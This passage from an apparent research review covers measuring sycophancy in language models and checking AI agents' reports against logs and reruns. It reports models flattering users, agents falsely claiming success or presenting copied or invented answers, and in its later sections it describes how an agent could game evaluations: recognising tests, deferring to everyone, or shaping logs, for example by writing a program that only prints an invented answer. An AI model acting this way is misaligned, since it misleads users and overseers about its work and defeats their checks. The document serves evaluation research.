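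The size of the score can mislead because it is a ratio. In the example of 80% and 40%, counting noes instead of yeses would give 60% and 20%, and a score of 0.48 for the same behaviour. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition. The formula adds a millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, and with 500 prompts a score that high is possible only if Mistral never gave the chosen answer when pushed away from it. If it had given that answer even once, the score would have been about 2.7.

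SWAY also has no third-party condition, so it would count the whole shift in the earlier example as sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a bare statement of certainty adds no facts. That is a fair assumption when the user and the model have read the same Reddit post, but not when the user could know something the model doesn't.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic didn't work reliably, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A better remedy was to show the models ten examples of considering what they would answer if the user had said the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the opinions were most certain. But the score for Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, fell to −0.37, meaning it said yes less than half as often when the user said yes as when the user said no.

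### Answers that change by chance

The same model often gives different answers when asked a question again, which a tester can mistake for sycophancy. Suppose a model randomly answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. If its first answer is B and the user objects, it will switch to A 70% of the time even if the objection has no effect.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran each conversation with and without the user's objection, asking the model to answer again in both cases. They tested eleven recent commercial models in about 760,000 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems without any objection. Counting changed answers alone would have attributed these changes to user objections.

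But chance doesn't explain everything. When the user fairly confidently took the opposite view on a moral question, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than it did without the objection. A mild challenge that offered no alternative view added only 5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points, respectively. The models' rankings under these two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy rate can't describe a model.

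An objection can also prompt a model to recheck and correct its answer. On arithmetic, Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 15% of its replies when there was no objection and in 70–91% under most of the polite objections. Most replies with new working ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore separates changes by direction. Agreement with the user can't explain why a model drops a right answer that she has just suggested.

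Other effects come from the wording of the test. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) found that a user's wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of a small Mistral model from 75% to 41%. Merely mentioning the wrong answer, for example as the name of a shop, lowered accuracy by about 12 points after allowing for the extra text. Subtracting this effect and a further point for the wording of the suggestion left about 22 points of the 34-point drop.

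*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar flaw in SycEval, the test of factual rebuttals. SycEval compares objections made before and after a model answers, but some of its early objections name a specific alternative while the matching late ones don't. Naming an alternative raised agreement with the user by 14 to 49 points in five comparisons using small open models. When both versions named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons.

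### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A model can get a perfect score on most of these tests by never changing its answer. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) closes this loophole by measuring both how often a model withstands pressure and how often it responds properly to evidence.

One controlled comparison uses puzzles with two possible answers and clues of known strength, so the correct probability is known. The prompt also states how reliable the user is. Suppose the clues make answer A 60% likely and the user says B. If she is right 80% of the time, her objection is evidence that lowers the chance of A to 27%, and the model should switch. If she is right only half the time, her objection is mere pressure, so A remains 60% likely and the model should stay with it.

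Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its answer under pressure 77% of the time. The user's reliability made little difference. The model switched 60% of the time when a reliable user disagreed and 54% of the time when the user was no more accurate than a coin flip.

Yang and Yeung then tried several remedies.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Withstood pressure | Responded to evidence |
|---|---|---|
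| Original | 28% | 88% |
| Trained only to withstand pressure | 100% | 1% |
| Corrected using a second run without the pressure | 100% | 100% |
| Trained to make that correction in one run | 73% | 97% |

The model trained only to withstand pressure would pass an ordinary sycophancy test, although it had become useless as an adviser. For the correction in the third row, Yang and Yeung ran the model on a prompt without the pressure but with the same evidence, then copied the internal activity that carried its answer into the original run. They present this as an upper bound because someone has to write that prompt. This is hard when a single sentence contains both pressure and evidence, such as "I've run this lab for twenty years and I'm telling you it's safe."

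### How a model could beat the comparison

If the tester subtracts the effect of a third party's opinion from the effect of the user's, a model can improve its score by deferring to everyone, as well as by being stubborn. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers, and its extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12. A tester who looked only at that difference would have concluded that the training had almost eliminated pleasing. But the model's shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so its total shift for the user's opinion fell only to 0.78.

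A model might also recognise the test, because few real users paste in a Reddit post, add one blunt opinion and ask for a one-word verdict. The model sees only one half of each pair, so it can't compare the two answers and make them match. But if it had learned to ignore opinions in such prompts, it could score close to zero and still flatter people in ordinary conversation. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models trained to do well on their score might learn surface habits, such as always disagreeing or hedging.

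Realistic tests would be harder to recognise. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends testing models within longer conversations, and suggests that having people try the prompts in their own chat windows may give the most realistic results. But the comparison needs a version of the question in which the model doesn't know the user's view. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may already know it, as would an analyst who has worked for the same boss for years. The starting figure of 50% could then already be biased towards her view.

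### Comparing claims with records

If an analyst tells every boss that he phoned three suppliers when he phoned none, a record of his calls would expose the false claim, but varying the boss's opinion would not. The upward deception tests described earlier compared agents' reports with records of what they did on tasks designed to fail. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to ordinary test results.

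The software looks for a claim of success in the agent's final message, then reruns the task's grading program on the files the agent saved. If the rerun confirms that the work failed, the software counts the claim as false. Using the rerun instead of the original score avoids blaming the agent for a grading mistake. The software also traces where each answer came from, such as a calculation, a file the agent read, or text the agent entered directly.

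Sediqin and colleagues tried this on 108 professional tasks, of which 97 had grading programs they could rerun.

| Agent | False claims of success | False claims with a clear defect in the work | Answers the agent hadn't earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 10 |

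The last column counts answers that the agent had copied or made up. These counts may be too low, especially for Gemini, because the software gave no verdict on 28 of Gemini's runs. Sonnet made the most false claims, but about half were milder overstatements, such as saying that every check had passed when its own numbers fell short. Any of the false claims may have been honest mistakes.

Sediqin and colleagues also rerun tasks to see whether the results are stable. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all their checks, as did 76 of 180 on a second set of tasks, Terminal-Bench. These figures measure how far one can trust a score, not how honest the agents are. Serious false claims affected only 7 of the 84 passes and 12 of the 180. On Terminal-Bench, the most common problem was that the agent didn't get the same result on a rerun.

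The method requires the agent's saved files, a grading program and a full log of the agent's actions. Tracing the answers also requires knowing the correct answer. A boss who doesn't know whether a project is worth funding can't do that part, but she can still check the analyst's claims about what he did.

### When the label misdescribes the record

Researchers use software to label logs because they don't have time to read thousands of them. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested how reliable these labels are. They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time, then labelled whether each model had rechecked its calculations and whether the wrong results had spread.

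In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and the model used 6 instead without comment. The software correctly recorded no recheck, but a reader might conclude that the model hadn't noticed the error. Models silently replaced between 10% and 85% of the wrong results whose effect the software could determine. If a model that did this reported that it had checked its figures, the log would seem to contradict it.

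The software more often made the opposite mistake in the 81 runs that a human reviewer went through. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, it credited a check that hadn't happened, for instance when a model stuck in a loop repeated a calculation. Its label for rechecking matched the reviewer's judgement in 83% of the runs, but marking every run as unchecked would have matched in 93%, because most runs contained no rechecking. Two other people, who couldn't see the labels, agreed with each other little better than chance, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a check.

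Even an accurate label applies only to the task at hand. Three models reran 41–70% of faulty calculations on the arithmetic problems, but no model reran any on the chemistry problems. When a database gave them a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of 702 cases. An agent can truthfully report what it looked up and still pass on an error, and the log will match its report.

Records can also be incomplete. On the chemistry problems, a server fault turned many of one model's requests for data into plain text and ended the runs. Counting those runs as failures would have put the model's accuracy at 52%, when it was 97% on the runs that worked. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, so a model that seems to have corrected something silently may have mentioned it there. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with the evidence for it, and stating whether the question applied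 and whether the run ended early.

### Records an agent can shape

An agent that can predict how software will check its log can shape the log to pass. If the software counts a repeated calculation as a check, the agent can run every calculation twice, even though the repeat adds no information. It can also make an invented answer look like the result of work. To report revenue of $48,750, for example, it could write a program that only prints that number, and the log would show the number as the program's output. Sediqin and colleagues tested their software by inserting correct answers into runs it had previously cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when the answer came from a program written just to output it.

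Records that agents write themselves are weaker still. An analyst's own list of his calls is just another self-report, but he can't easily alter the phone company's bill. Similarly, the software that runs an AI agent's tools can keep the log somewhere the agent can't edit it. But the phone bill shows only that the analyst made the calls, so his boss would have to call a few of the suppliers to find out what they told him.
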